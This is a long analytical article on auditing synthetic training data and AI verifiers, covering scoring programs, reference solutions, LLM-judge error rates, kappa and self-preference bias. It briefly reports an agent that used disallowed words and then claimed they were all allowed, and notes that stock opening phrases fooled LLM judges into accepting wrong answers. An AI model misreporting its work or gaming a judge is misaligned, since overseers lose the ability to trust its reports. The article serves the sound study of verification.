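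The false-accept rate probably depends on the agent. In a separate test, an untrained model with 8 billion parameters passed only 13% to 14% of VERIGEN's tasks, so the programs can't have been accepting a quarter of its failures. A weak agent's failures may be more obvious, in which case scoring errors become more common as an agent improves.

A published example suggests how a scoring program can run without errors and still give the wrong score. The task is to apply one style throughout a presentation. The program collects every value it finds for that style, skips any text where it finds none, and awards a point if the only value collected is the right one. Suppose the style is a font and the program can't detect fonts that text inherits from the presentation's template. An agent that changes only one text box would then pass. An agent that changes the template, arguably the better method,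 would fail because the program would find no values.

When a model passes a task, that is good evidence that the task is possible only if the scoring is reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about half of 300 VERIGEN tasks, and most of the tasks it passed are probably possible. The tasks it failed may include impossible tasks, hard tasks and tasks with a faulty scoring program, and the pass rate doesn't show how many there are of each.

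### Reference solutions and the tests written after them

A reference solution avoids some of this uncertainty because it records one way to complete the task. In LiteCoder-Terminal, one LLM agent writes the detailed instruction, another sets up the environment, and another writes a script that is supposed to complete the task. The pipeline writes the tests that will score other agents only after these steps. Peng and colleagues call the script a "constructive solvability check", because a working script shows that the task can be done.

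The script has to be run, though, and its result checked, because a script can finish without an error after writing the wrong answer to a file. The check that Peng and colleagues describe at the end of each stage only confirms that the expected files exist, which is much weaker evidence. A stricter pipeline would run the script in a fresh environment, then run the tests, and keep the task only if they passed. RODS checks its reference calls in much the same way.

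Passing the tests isn't conclusive either if whoever wrote them had already seen the solution. Peng and colleagues warn that such tests can easily overfit, accepting that solution but rejecting other valid ones. Suppose a task requires a file listing customers and their total spending, and the reference solution happens to sort them by name. A test that compares the file line by line will fail an agent that sorts by spending, even though the instruction didn't specify an order.

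To prevent this, their prompt makes the LLM revise each test in four steps. The LLM drafts the test, then imagines a lazy student who hands in an empty file, incorrect data or a made-up answer. The test is too weak if that student would pass. Next, the LLM imagines an expert who solves the task in a different way, and the test is too strict if the expert would fail. Finally, it writes an improved version. This procedure is sensible, but the LLM only imagines the two attempts. Terminal-World runs a version of the lazy-student check by requiring every test to fail in the environment before any agent has acted.

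That check finds tests that are too weak but can't find ones that are too strict. Cheng, Wang and colleagues gave four LLM judges 300 runs that had failed their tests. By majority vote, the judges thought that 67.7% of the runs had completed the task. The researchers conclude that most of the steps in these runs were correct. The tests may well have been too strict, but the judges may also have been too lenient. In one run from the paper's error analysis, an agent had to fix a document's layout by swapping words for permitted synonyms. It used words that weren't on the list, then reported that they were all allowed. An LLM judge could easily believe such a report. Without human labels for the 300 runs, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement comes from strict tests and how much from lenient judges.

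### When a strong model fails

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, trained the X-Coder models on generated competitive programming problems. They had GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, attempt each problem, and removed those where GPT-5's program passed none of the tests, about 36.9% of the total. They argue that if such a capable model fails completely, the problem is probably ambiguous or incomplete.

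Failing every test is a stronger warning sign that a task is impossible than failing only some. On a hard but solvable problem, a program that is too slow or mishandles a rare case will usually pass a few of the easier tests. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a very low score can also come from wrong answers in the tests. Their pipeline has several models solve each problem and takes the most common output as correct, so if most of the models make the same mistake, a correct program fails.

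The method can also remove problems that are possible but too hard for the model. *Terminal-World* has the best evidence of this. On 500 of its tasks, the model that produced the training examples succeeded 27.6% of the time on its own and 39.6% of the time with the step-by-step guide. So it completed at least 60 tasks with the guide that it had failed without it. A filter based on its unaided attempts would have thrown out those 60 possible tasks, assuming that the tests scored them correctly. (It would also have thrown out the hardest useful examples, which are often the ones a developer most wants.)

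Whether a problem gets solved also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 passed every test in a single attempt on 67% of the problems that Wu and colleagues kept, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on only 28%. A newer model might therefore solve some of the 36.9%.

In a human audit of 150 problems from the training set, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had correct test answers. Nearly all the wrong answers came from problems that asked for a function without saying how to read input or print output, and whose tests expected an empty output. Presumably the models had written programs that defined the function and printed nothing, and the vote had then recorded the empty output as correct. A strong solver such as GPT-5 would not expose this fault, because it could pass the test by writing the same kind of program. Wu and colleagues added a simple rule that catches it.

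Like the audit of Self-Instruct, this one covered only what the filters had kept. Auditing 150 removed problems would show how many of those were fine, and it would take no more work than the first audit.

### Strategies that should fail

A program that prints nothing should never pass a programming test, and *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a systematic check. It tests agents that manage non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records of who owns a unique digital item. An agent can complete a request, declare it infeasible or ask the user a question, and each task has one correct ending.

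In one task, a user wants to send token number 70 to Bob but keep the 50 units of digital currency in an account attached to the token. Whoever owns the token controls the account. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then send the token. If the account is locked, sending the token would also give Bob the money, so the agent should stop.

Before accepting a generated task, the pipeline runs some very simple strategies on it:

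| Strategy | Tasks it should pass |
|---|---|
| Do nothing and report success | Feasible tasks whose goal was already met at the start |
| Always declare the task infeasible | All the infeasible tasks and no others |
| Always ask a question | All the tasks that need clarification and no others |
| Follow the reference solution | The task it was written for |

If one of these strategies passes when it should fail, or the reverse, the researchers revise the template that produced the task. The checks need no LLM, use almost no compute and test the scoring as well as the task. They would immediately catch a scoring program that always returned "success", but they won't catch subtler errors, such as a program that accepts a nearly complete job.

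Wang and colleagues also require evidence from the blockchain for every task they label infeasible. They can require this because they define infeasibility narrowly. A task is infeasible if no sequence of transactions would achieve the goal, counting only transactions that the agent's accounts can sign, on contracts the agent knows about and within a fixed budget. Proving a task infeasible is much harder on a desktop computer, where there are far more possible actions to rule out.

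The locked account also shows that a task's wording isn't always enough to judge whether it is possible. Wang and colleagues built 231 pairs of tasks with identical requests but one differing fact about the blockchain. In 220 of these pairs, the correct ending also differs, so an LLM that saw only the request would get at least one of the two tasks wrong.

People also find it hard to judge tasks by reading them. When the researchers reviewed all 213 tasks used for testing, the first reviewer raised concerns about 54 of them, despite having the evidence and the reference solutions. Checking the contract code settled 40 of these, a second reviewer looked at the rest, and an author decided the last five disputes. The researchers kept every original label. This result supports the automatic checks, although it would have been more convincing if an outside referee had decided the disputed cases.

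### What a solver can prove

For some kinds of task, a pipeline can replace tests with a proof. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) generated tasks in which a model must turn a written requirement into an access-control policy, a set of rules about who may do what. The policies are in Cedar, a language designed for analysis by a solver, which is a program that looks for a counterexample among all possible cases and can often prove that there is none.

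Each task has a plan made up of three kinds of check. Let A(P) be the set of requests that a policy P allows, R a reference policy, and D the range of requests that the check covers.

- A ceiling check requires that P allow nothing in D that R forbids: A(P) ∩ D ⊆ A(R).
- A floor check requires that P allow everything in D that R allows: A(R) ∩ D ⊆ A(P).
- A liveness check requires that P allow at least one request in D that R allows: A(P) ∩ A(R) ∩ D ≠ ∅.

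Together, the checks rule out trivial answers. A policy that forbids everything passes every ceiling check but fails any liveness check, while one that allows everything passes the floor and liveness checks but fails any ceiling that forbids something.

The pipeline keeps a task only if a stored target policy passes the whole plan. This proves that the task is possible, because at least one policy satisfies the plan. It is a stronger guarantee than a reference solution that passes a few tests, because the solver covers every possible request.

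The solver's approval doesn't prove that the plan matches the written requirement. Zhou and colleagues describe correctness as "relative to the plan". One of their requirements lets finance managers make payments only in business hours and only on approved invoices unless they are using the corporate network. Zhou and colleagues apply the exception only to the approval, so a manager on the corporate network still can't pay an invoice at 10 pm. But someone could also read the exception as lifting both restrictions. If the plan had followed that reading, the solver would have approved a different policy.

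This matters when the tasks are used to score models. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.87% of the test requirements, but only 33.60% of its policies passed the whole plan. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.67%. Many of the failures are probably real mistakes, since it is easy to write an exception that removes too many restrictions. Some could be reasonable readings that the plan didn't allow for, and the solver treats both the same.

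The solver can still make the remaining judgment easier. When a policy fails a ceiling or floor check, the solver usually produces a specific request that shows why, such as the payment at 10 pm. A person who can't read Cedar can then decide whether the original sentence permits that payment.

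## How often are LLM verifiers right about content?

Pipelines use an LLM verifier for questions that no program or solver can settle, such as whether an agent really did what the user asked. Researchers measure how often the verifier is right by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have looked at the same records. The results vary widely. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that one LLM judge of web-browsing tasks agreed with people on 48% of the runs in one test set. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, report 97% agreement for a judge of desktop tasks. Dataset builders who test their own verifiers often get a figure near 90%, but these figures don't all measure the same thing.

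### Three results near 90%

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, generated training examples for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their pipeline takes a successful run that people have checked, stops it partway through, and has an agent do a different task from that point. An LLM then writes a task description based on what the agent did. The verifier, another LLM step, reads the description, the actions and the screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers took 100 runs at random "after verification" and had people judge them without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The people agreed with the verifier on 87 runs (95% confidence interval: 79.0% to 92.2%).

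Wei and colleagues call this the verifier's accuracy, but they seem to have sampled only runs that it had accepted. An appendix describes the sample as "automatically verified" trajectories. If so, 87% is the share of kept runs that are good, and the other 13% are bad. In the full dataset of 1,777 runs, that would mean about 230 bad ones, or anywhere from 140 to 370 given the interval. Like the audits of Self-Instruct and *X-Coder* (2026), this one can't provide a false-accept rate or a false-reject rate, because both require a look at the discarded runs. (Wei and colleagues say that most of the 13 were minor, borderline cases.)

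*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built long desktop tasks by chaining short ones together, with an LLM verifier checking each short task from screenshots. People reviewed a random sample of 100 tasks across six difficulty levels and agreed with the verifier on 88% of them.

Xie and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they altered runs that people had confirmed as successful. In the near-miss variants, they changed something that mattered, for example by saving a file under almost the right name or in a similar-looking folder. The verifier wrongly accepted 12% of these (the false-accept rate). In the harmless variants, they resized a window or opened extra tabs. The verifier correctly accepted 94% of these and wrongly rejected 6% (the false-reject rate). These rates may differ for other kinds of errors.

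The 12% is hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues report percentages but not the number of variants. If it was 3 out of 25, the true rate could be from 3% to 31%, and if it was 60 out of 500, from 9% to 15%. The verifier also works from screenshots with less than a quarter of the original pixels, which may make an almost correct file name hard to read.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the source of the third result, describes a dataset for teaching agents how much access to give their helpers. The judge, GLM-5.2, rejected 1,542 of 4,413 generated runs. The researchers sampled 100 runs before this filtering, so their sample, unlike Wei and colleagues', should include rejected runs as well as accepted ones. But they compared GLM-5.2's decisions with those of another model, GPT-6 Sol, rather than with human labels. The two models agreed on 91% of the sampled runs.

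This figure measures how often the models agreed, not how often they were right. On each of the nine runs where they disagreed, one of them must be wrong, so they made at least nine errors between them. The total could be higher, because both could be wrong about any of the other 91. GLM-5.2 was also judging runs it had generated itself. Zeng and colleagues' comparison for ToolLoop, in which people agreed with 94 of 100 judgments, is better evidence in this respect.

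### Why one agreement figure is not enough

A single agreement percentage can mislead even when it comes from a comparison with people. The scoring programs in SCALECUA, for example, agreed with experts on 82.5% of runs but accepted 26% of the failures. For training data, the most important quantity is usually the share of kept records that are bad, b·a / (b·a + (1 − b)(1 − r)), where b is the share of candidates that are bad, a is the false-accept rate and r is the false-reject rate. Overall accuracy is instead 1 − b·a − (1 − b)·r.

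Suppose a generator writes 1,000 records and 300 of them are bad. Two verifiers each wrongly reject 6% of the good records, but one accepts 12% of the bad ones, as in Xie and colleagues' test, and the other accepts half.

| | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 12% | 50% |
| Good records kept | 658 | 658 |
| Bad records kept | 36 | 150 |
| Bad share of kept records | 5% | 19% |
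| Overall accuracy | 92% | 81% |

The second verifier is 81% accurate but leaves more than four times as many bad records in the dataset as the first. Its accuracy stays fairly high because most of the candidates are good and it judges those well. With a better generator, accuracy is even less informative. If only 5% of the candidates were bad, the two verifiers would score 94% and 92%.

In a real example, Rosset and colleagues tested several LLM judges against in-house experts' labels on 140 runs by a small web-browsing agent. The published rates imply that about 42% of the runs were failures, which lets us calculate the last column.

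| Judge | Accuracy | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Bad share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, using GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 24% | 30% |
| WebJudge, using GPT-5.2 | 64% | 7% | 57% | 11% |
| Universal Verifier, using GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1% | 32% | 1% |

WebVoyager is slightly more accurate than WebJudge, but a dataset filtered with it would have nearly three times the share of failures. However, WebJudge discards more than half of the good runs. Whether a developer accepts that loss might depend on how much it costs to generate more runs.

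A newer model can make a judge stricter without making it much more accurate. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the judge in WebVoyager, the false-accept rate fell from 45% to 10%, but the false-reject rate rose from 24% to 44%, and accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%.

Rosset and colleagues' own system, the Universal Verifier, writes a checklist for each task and looks for the screenshots most relevant to each item. Its results on these runs probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers developed it over 32 rounds of experiments and measured its progress against human labels. On another 106 runs, labeled by outside annotators, its false-accept rate was 8% and its false-reject rate was 31%.

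A verifier can be less accurate than accepting every item and still be useful. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, a clinician reviewed 60 synthetic items and rejected 10. A screen based on Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 9 of those 10 but passed only 33 of the 50 good items, so it was right about 42 of the 60 (70%). Accepting everything would have been right about 50 (83%). But the screen would have reduced the share of bad items from 17% to 3%, which in medicine may be well worth losing 17 good items. The sample is small, and the results depend on one clinician's judgment.

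Some researchers try to correct for easy agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each answered "yes" and "no" at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), an LLM labeled the errors in agents' attempts at reasoning problems. It agreed with people on 88.0% of the labels, the same figure as in AgentSynth. But any particular error is absent from most attempts, so chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, and kappa was only 0.538. The two human annotators agreed with each other about as often as the LLM agreed with them, so the task may be unclear. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) has a more extreme case. For one behavior, 75 of 81 human labels were negative, so a detector that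 always answered "no" would agree with people 93% of the time. The actual detector had a kappa of 0.29.

Kappa improves on raw agreement, but a lenient verifier and a strict one can have the same kappa. WebVoyager with GPT-4o and WebJudge with GPT-5.2 have kappas of 0.31 and 0.33, although they make opposite kinds of errors.

### The errors that are hardest to see

A verifier's false-accept rate also depends on the type of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this by planting errors in step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations. They first screened out explanations that already had errors, and then made one of three changes:

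- For an omission, they deleted a step that the conclusion needed and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they reversed one of the explanation's claims.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

Six models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. People showed the same pattern, catching 69%, 66% and 39% respectively. Omissions are probably harder to catch because the reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas contradictions and invented details are on the page. The missing email in Chavan's two-call task is an omission.

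Park and colleagues then compared three prompts. The first asked whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three types of error, and the third also told the judge to check for a missing premise. The last column below gives the formula's result for a dataset in which 30% of the records have an omission and the rest are clean.

| Prompt | Clean explanations wrongly flagged | Omissions caught | Bad share of kept records |
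|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 27% |
| Definitions of error types | 20% | 79% | 10% |
| Definitions and a check for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 8% |

With the general question, filtering would reduce the share of bad records only from 30% to 27%. Adding the definitions helps a lot and doesn't discard any more good records. The last prompt catches a few more omissions but discards half of the clean explanations. It also catches only 82% of contradictions and 80% of hallucinations, compared with 98% and 99% for the second prompt.

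Asking the same question again helps much less. In a separate test, Park and colleagues made five calls for each explanation, and 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five. A majority vote over those calls would have missed more.

The subject of these experiments differs greatly from most synthetic data, so the exact percentages may not apply there. Park and colleagues also point out that a developer can write a prompt about omissions only after realizing that omissions are a problem, and that the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody has thought of.

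*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies naturally occurring errors. The researchers gave 18 models a research report or the log of a coding agent's work, along with one requirement at a time from a rubric (a list of requirements for a good answer), and asked whether the output met that requirement. Humans had labeled all 2,458 cases.

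The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. A model that always answers "met" scores 50%. On the coding logs, its plain accuracy would have been 83%, because the agents had met 698 of the 843 requirements.

The best model scored 94.7% on the research reports, compared with 94.5% for people. A different model was best on the coding logs, with 89.4% compared with 90.5% for people. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from settling disagreements between the same two groups of annotators. The coding logs are probably harder because they are about seven times as long, and the evidence for a requirement may be scattered over many tool calls.

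Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' mistakes and found two main types. One is partial satisfaction, in which the model finds some relevant evidence and treats the whole requirement as met. In their example, an assistant's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secret keys or to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but names the rule. This breaks the requirement not to quote or paraphrase the hidden instructions, but the LLM judge passes the reply because the assistant protected the key.

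In requirement expansion, the model adds a condition that isn't in the requirement, such as a particular wording. This leads to false rejects, while partial satisfaction leads to false accepts. Rosset and colleagues found a similar problem when LLMs wrote the rubrics, which often contained "phantom criteria" that were neither in the task nor needed to complete it. They also found that an LLM that writes and applies a rubric in the same call tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did, so their system writes the rubric before it is given the run.

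Telling a judge to be strict can help one model and hurt another. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that told the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On the coding logs, it raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, one of the better ones, by 9.2. A model's strictness can also vary with the task. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about coding logs and too lenient about research reports. Even the best models made largely different mistakes from one another.

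Checking several requirements in one call also reduces accuracy. On the coding logs, every tested model did worse with four or five requirements per call, often by more than ten points. This matters for dataset builders, who often put several criteria into one prompt to save money, as Liu and colleagues did with the five in APIGen's semantic checker. The loss may be small for short records, as it was for the research reports.

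### How to audit a verifier

Shi and colleagues' audit of CUA-Universe is one of the better-designed audits. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scores agents' runs in 16 desktop applications. For each application, they took 30 runs the judge had accepted and 30 it had rejected, and three annotators labeled them without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were fully successful and the other five were partly successful. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 were fully successful.

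Shi and colleagues call the last result a false-negative rate of 5.2%, but it is the share of rejected runs that were good, not the share of good runs that were rejected. To calculate the false-reject rate, the two samples have to go back into their real proportions, since the judge accepted about 53% of all runs. Per 1,000 runs, this gives:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully successful** | 524 | 25 |
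| **Not fully successful** | 5 | 446 |

The false-reject rate is therefore 25 out of 549, or 4.6%, and the false-accept rate is 5 out of 451, or about 1%. One reason for these very good results may be that the judge can read command output and evidence about exported files as well as screenshots.

A sample of kept records directly measures the quality of the dataset. A sample of discarded records shows how much good material the verifier rejects and whether it treats some kinds of record unfairly. A developer needs both samples to calculate the verifier's error rates, which help predict the results with a better or worse generator.

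Reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the verifier's. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 records, confirmed all of them in one step. The researchers acknowledge that this favors agreement. Blind reviewers can miss faults, however. Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators judged each run blind and then saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had presumably overlooked a real fault, though others may have deferred to a confident explanation. Recording the blind label first and reviewing disagreements afterwards preserves both the independent judgment and any later correction.

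LLMs can replace some human labeling. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies labeled 150 runs. People then labeled all 74 runs where the models disagreed and a sample of 30 where they agreed. The sample is essential because reviewing only disagreements would miss any mistake that both models made.

A random sample may contain few bad records, and many of those may be obvious. An auditor can plant near-misses, as Xie and colleagues did, to get as many subtle errors as they want, with labels known in advance. For restaurant bookings, the auditor could change a party of four to two, move the date by a day, or delete one of two requested actions. The harmless variants are just as important, because a verifier that rejected everything would catch every near-miss.

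However, planted errors may not resemble the generator's own. A model that misunderstands a request can write a record that is wrong but internally consistent, and simple edits rarely produce errors of this kind. The audit should therefore include the generator's real mistakes, taken from records that reviewers marked as bad.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for different models' outputs, so a verifier needs a new audit when the generator changes. Results for WebVoyager's judge suggest how much agreement with people can vary between settings. Rosset and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in its original validation, when it used an older model, but 67% and 48% of the time on their two datasets when it used GPT-4o.

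Audits also need to be larger than many people expect. If the true error rate is x, the chance of finding no errors in 100 records is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when x is about 3%, so the error rate could still be about 3% even if an audit of 100 records finds no errors. More generally, finding no errors in n records rules out rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 records without an error.

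For the false-accept rate, n includes only the bad records. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of the bad records in an audit:

| Bad records in the audit | Accepted | 95% interval for the false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |

If a fifth of the candidates are bad, a reviewer has to read about 500 random candidates to find 100 bad ones. This is why Zhou and colleagues had only 31 bad images in their audit, even though they included discarded records. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends publishing both of a judge's rates with confidence intervals, along with the size of the human-labeled set. Few of the dataset papers above report all of these.

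With both rates, a developer can also correct the verifier's own estimate of quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of outputs an imperfect judge passes is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct. If the verifier passes a share p of the candidates, then p = b·a + (1 − b)(1 − r), and rearranging gives

b = (1 − r − p) / (1 − r − a).

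The second verifier in the earlier example passes 808 of 1,000 candidates. It rejects about 19%, but the formula recovers the true share of bad candidates, which is 30%. The correction becomes unreliable as a approaches 1 − r, because the verifier then passes bad records almost as often as good ones.

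## Do models overlook the kinds of error they make themselves?

Some pipelines use the same model to write and judge records, as *From Procedures to Permissions* did with GLM-5.2. Such a verifier can be accurate on average and still miss the errors its own generator makes. Suppose an audit contains equal numbers of bad records from ten models, and the verifier catches 96% of the errors from nine of them but only 35% from the tenth. It catches 90% overall, but if the tenth model writes the dataset, 65% of the bad records get through.

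A verifier might pass its generator's errors for any of three reasons:

- It may be lenient and pass most wrong answers, whoever wrote them.
- It may favor answers written the way it would write them, right or wrong.
- It may have the same gap in its knowledge or perception. A model that mistakes the spleen for the liver when it answers a question will probably do so again when it checks the answer.

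The remedy depends on why a model overlooks its own kinds of error. A stricter prompt might fix leniency, and hiding the generator's wording should fix a preference for that wording, but neither gives a model knowledge it lacks.

### Leniency

LLM verifiers are lenient in many tests, though not in all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers used in training, reports that one LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions, was too strict, accepting 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Some leniency has little to do with an answer's content. Single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false-accept rate of Llama-3-70B to 80.6%, although OpenAI's o1 accepted only 6.0%.

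Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on five datasets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular abnormality. Each model first answered the questions. Then, in a fresh conversation, it received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

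On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The false-accept rate was higher than the false-reject rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. In another test, one of the models, Phi-4, judged the opposite answer to yes-or-no questions on which it had already accepted an answer. It accepted both answers in 63 of 68 cases.

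### Own errors and other models' errors

The 71.0% figure doesn't show whether a model is especially lenient about its own errors, because each model judged only itself. To find out, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, without saying which model had written which answer. This produced 122,364 judgments. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake.

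The researchers fitted a statistical model that adjusts for how lenient each verifier is, how convincing each model's errors are, and differences between datasets and questions. After this adjustment, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance ranging from 2.32 times higher (for Lingshu-7B) to 8.53 times higher (for MedGemma).

If a verifier accepts a share p of wrong answers, its odds of accepting a wrong answer are p / (1 − p). A verifier that accepts 80% of them has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four acceptances for each rejection. The odds ratio divides the odds for the verifier's own errors by the odds for other models' errors. The table shows what the two extreme ratios would mean for verifiers of different leniency.

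| Accepts of other models' errors | Accepts of its own, odds ratio 2.32 | Accepts of its own, odds ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

Auditing such a verifier with other models' errors would therefore underestimate how many of its own errors it accepts, sometimes by a lot.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the models simply favored their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10 points. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for errors (95% confidence interval: 2 to 12), but this varied a lot between models. Three models had a clearly stronger preference for their own errors, two had almost the same preference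 for both, and for Phi-4 the pattern was reversed.

The researchers conclude that a model's general preference for its own answers can't explain the whole effect. That seems right, but the 10 points for correct answers may not come from such a preference either. A model that has answered a question correctly probably knows the answer and will recognize it. When another model has answered correctly, the verifier may not know the answer and may reject it. This difference in knowledge would lead a verifier to accept its own correct answers more often than another model's, even without any bias towards familiar text.

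Self-checking also works poorly outside medicine. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine text benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles and factual questions. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and training in reasoning raised that share further in the two model families where the researchers could test this.

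This may be because newer models already check their work while they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already checked its answer, the remaining errors are those the check missed, and a second check is unlikely to find many of them.

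### A preference for familiar text

Research had already found that LLM judges prefer their own text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies of this bias, many from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, for example, found that LLM judges could recognize their own output and favored it.

Li and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to other models trained on the judge's output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then picked the better answer from pairs of the students' answers.

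Their preference leakage score measures how much a judge favors its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess and the corresponding one for Gemini's student. The results for GPT and Gemini models were:

| Relation between judge and generator | Score |
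|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but a different series | 2.8% |

The effect varied between pairs of models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, the score was close to zero.

The judges identified their own student models' answers little better than chance, so recognition is unlikely to explain the bias. Style and format explain more of it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger for writing and programming.

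For synthetic data, this is mainly a concern when the verifier grades quality, for example by choosing the best of several essays. A related judge may then fill the dataset with one model's habits. The results are weaker evidence on whether a verifier accepts wrong answers, because most of the comparisons had no correct answer. In a separate test with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models trained on its output 17.8 points more often than it wrongly preferred answers from competing models. Changing the prompt didn't help, but adjusting the scores with held-out examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

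### Solving the problem again

If a model accepted its own errors only because it liked the wording or deferred to the proposed answer, hiding the answer should solve the problem. Jin and colleagues therefore gave each model the image and the question again, without its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer had been wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. A stricter scoring of 1,503 wrong answers gave this breakdown:

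| Result of the second attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Same error | 75.7% |
| Different or unclear error | 16.0% |
| Correct answer | 8.3% |

This is the study's best evidence that a model has the same gaps from one attempt to the next, because the first attempt could not have influenced the second. Some repetition is unsurprising when the same model gets the same picture and question, but a verifier that checks an answer by working it out again is in exactly that situation.

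When the researchers marked the relevant part of the image in 194 cases, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.6 points, but acceptance of correct answers also fell by 6.4. The models became slightly stricter without getting reliably better at telling the two apart, so looking in the wrong place does not fully explain their errors.

These results come from small models in a field where checking an answer is nearly as hard as giving one. To confirm that a scan shows a tumor, a model has to find the tumor. On a sample of benchmarks, false-accept rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for ordinary ones. Other tasks are much easier to check than to solve, such as a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but can be checked by looking at the rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on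 factual questions, where the verifier needs to know the same fact as the generator.

### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

An error can also be hard for every verifier to catch, including those unrelated to the model that made it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, giving 225 pairs. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. To compare the generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

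Most verifiers accepted most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, but the share of wrong solutions they caught depended heavily on the generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so similar training may explain some of this difference. But nearly all the verifiers caught a smaller share of errors as the generators improved, in all three subject areas.

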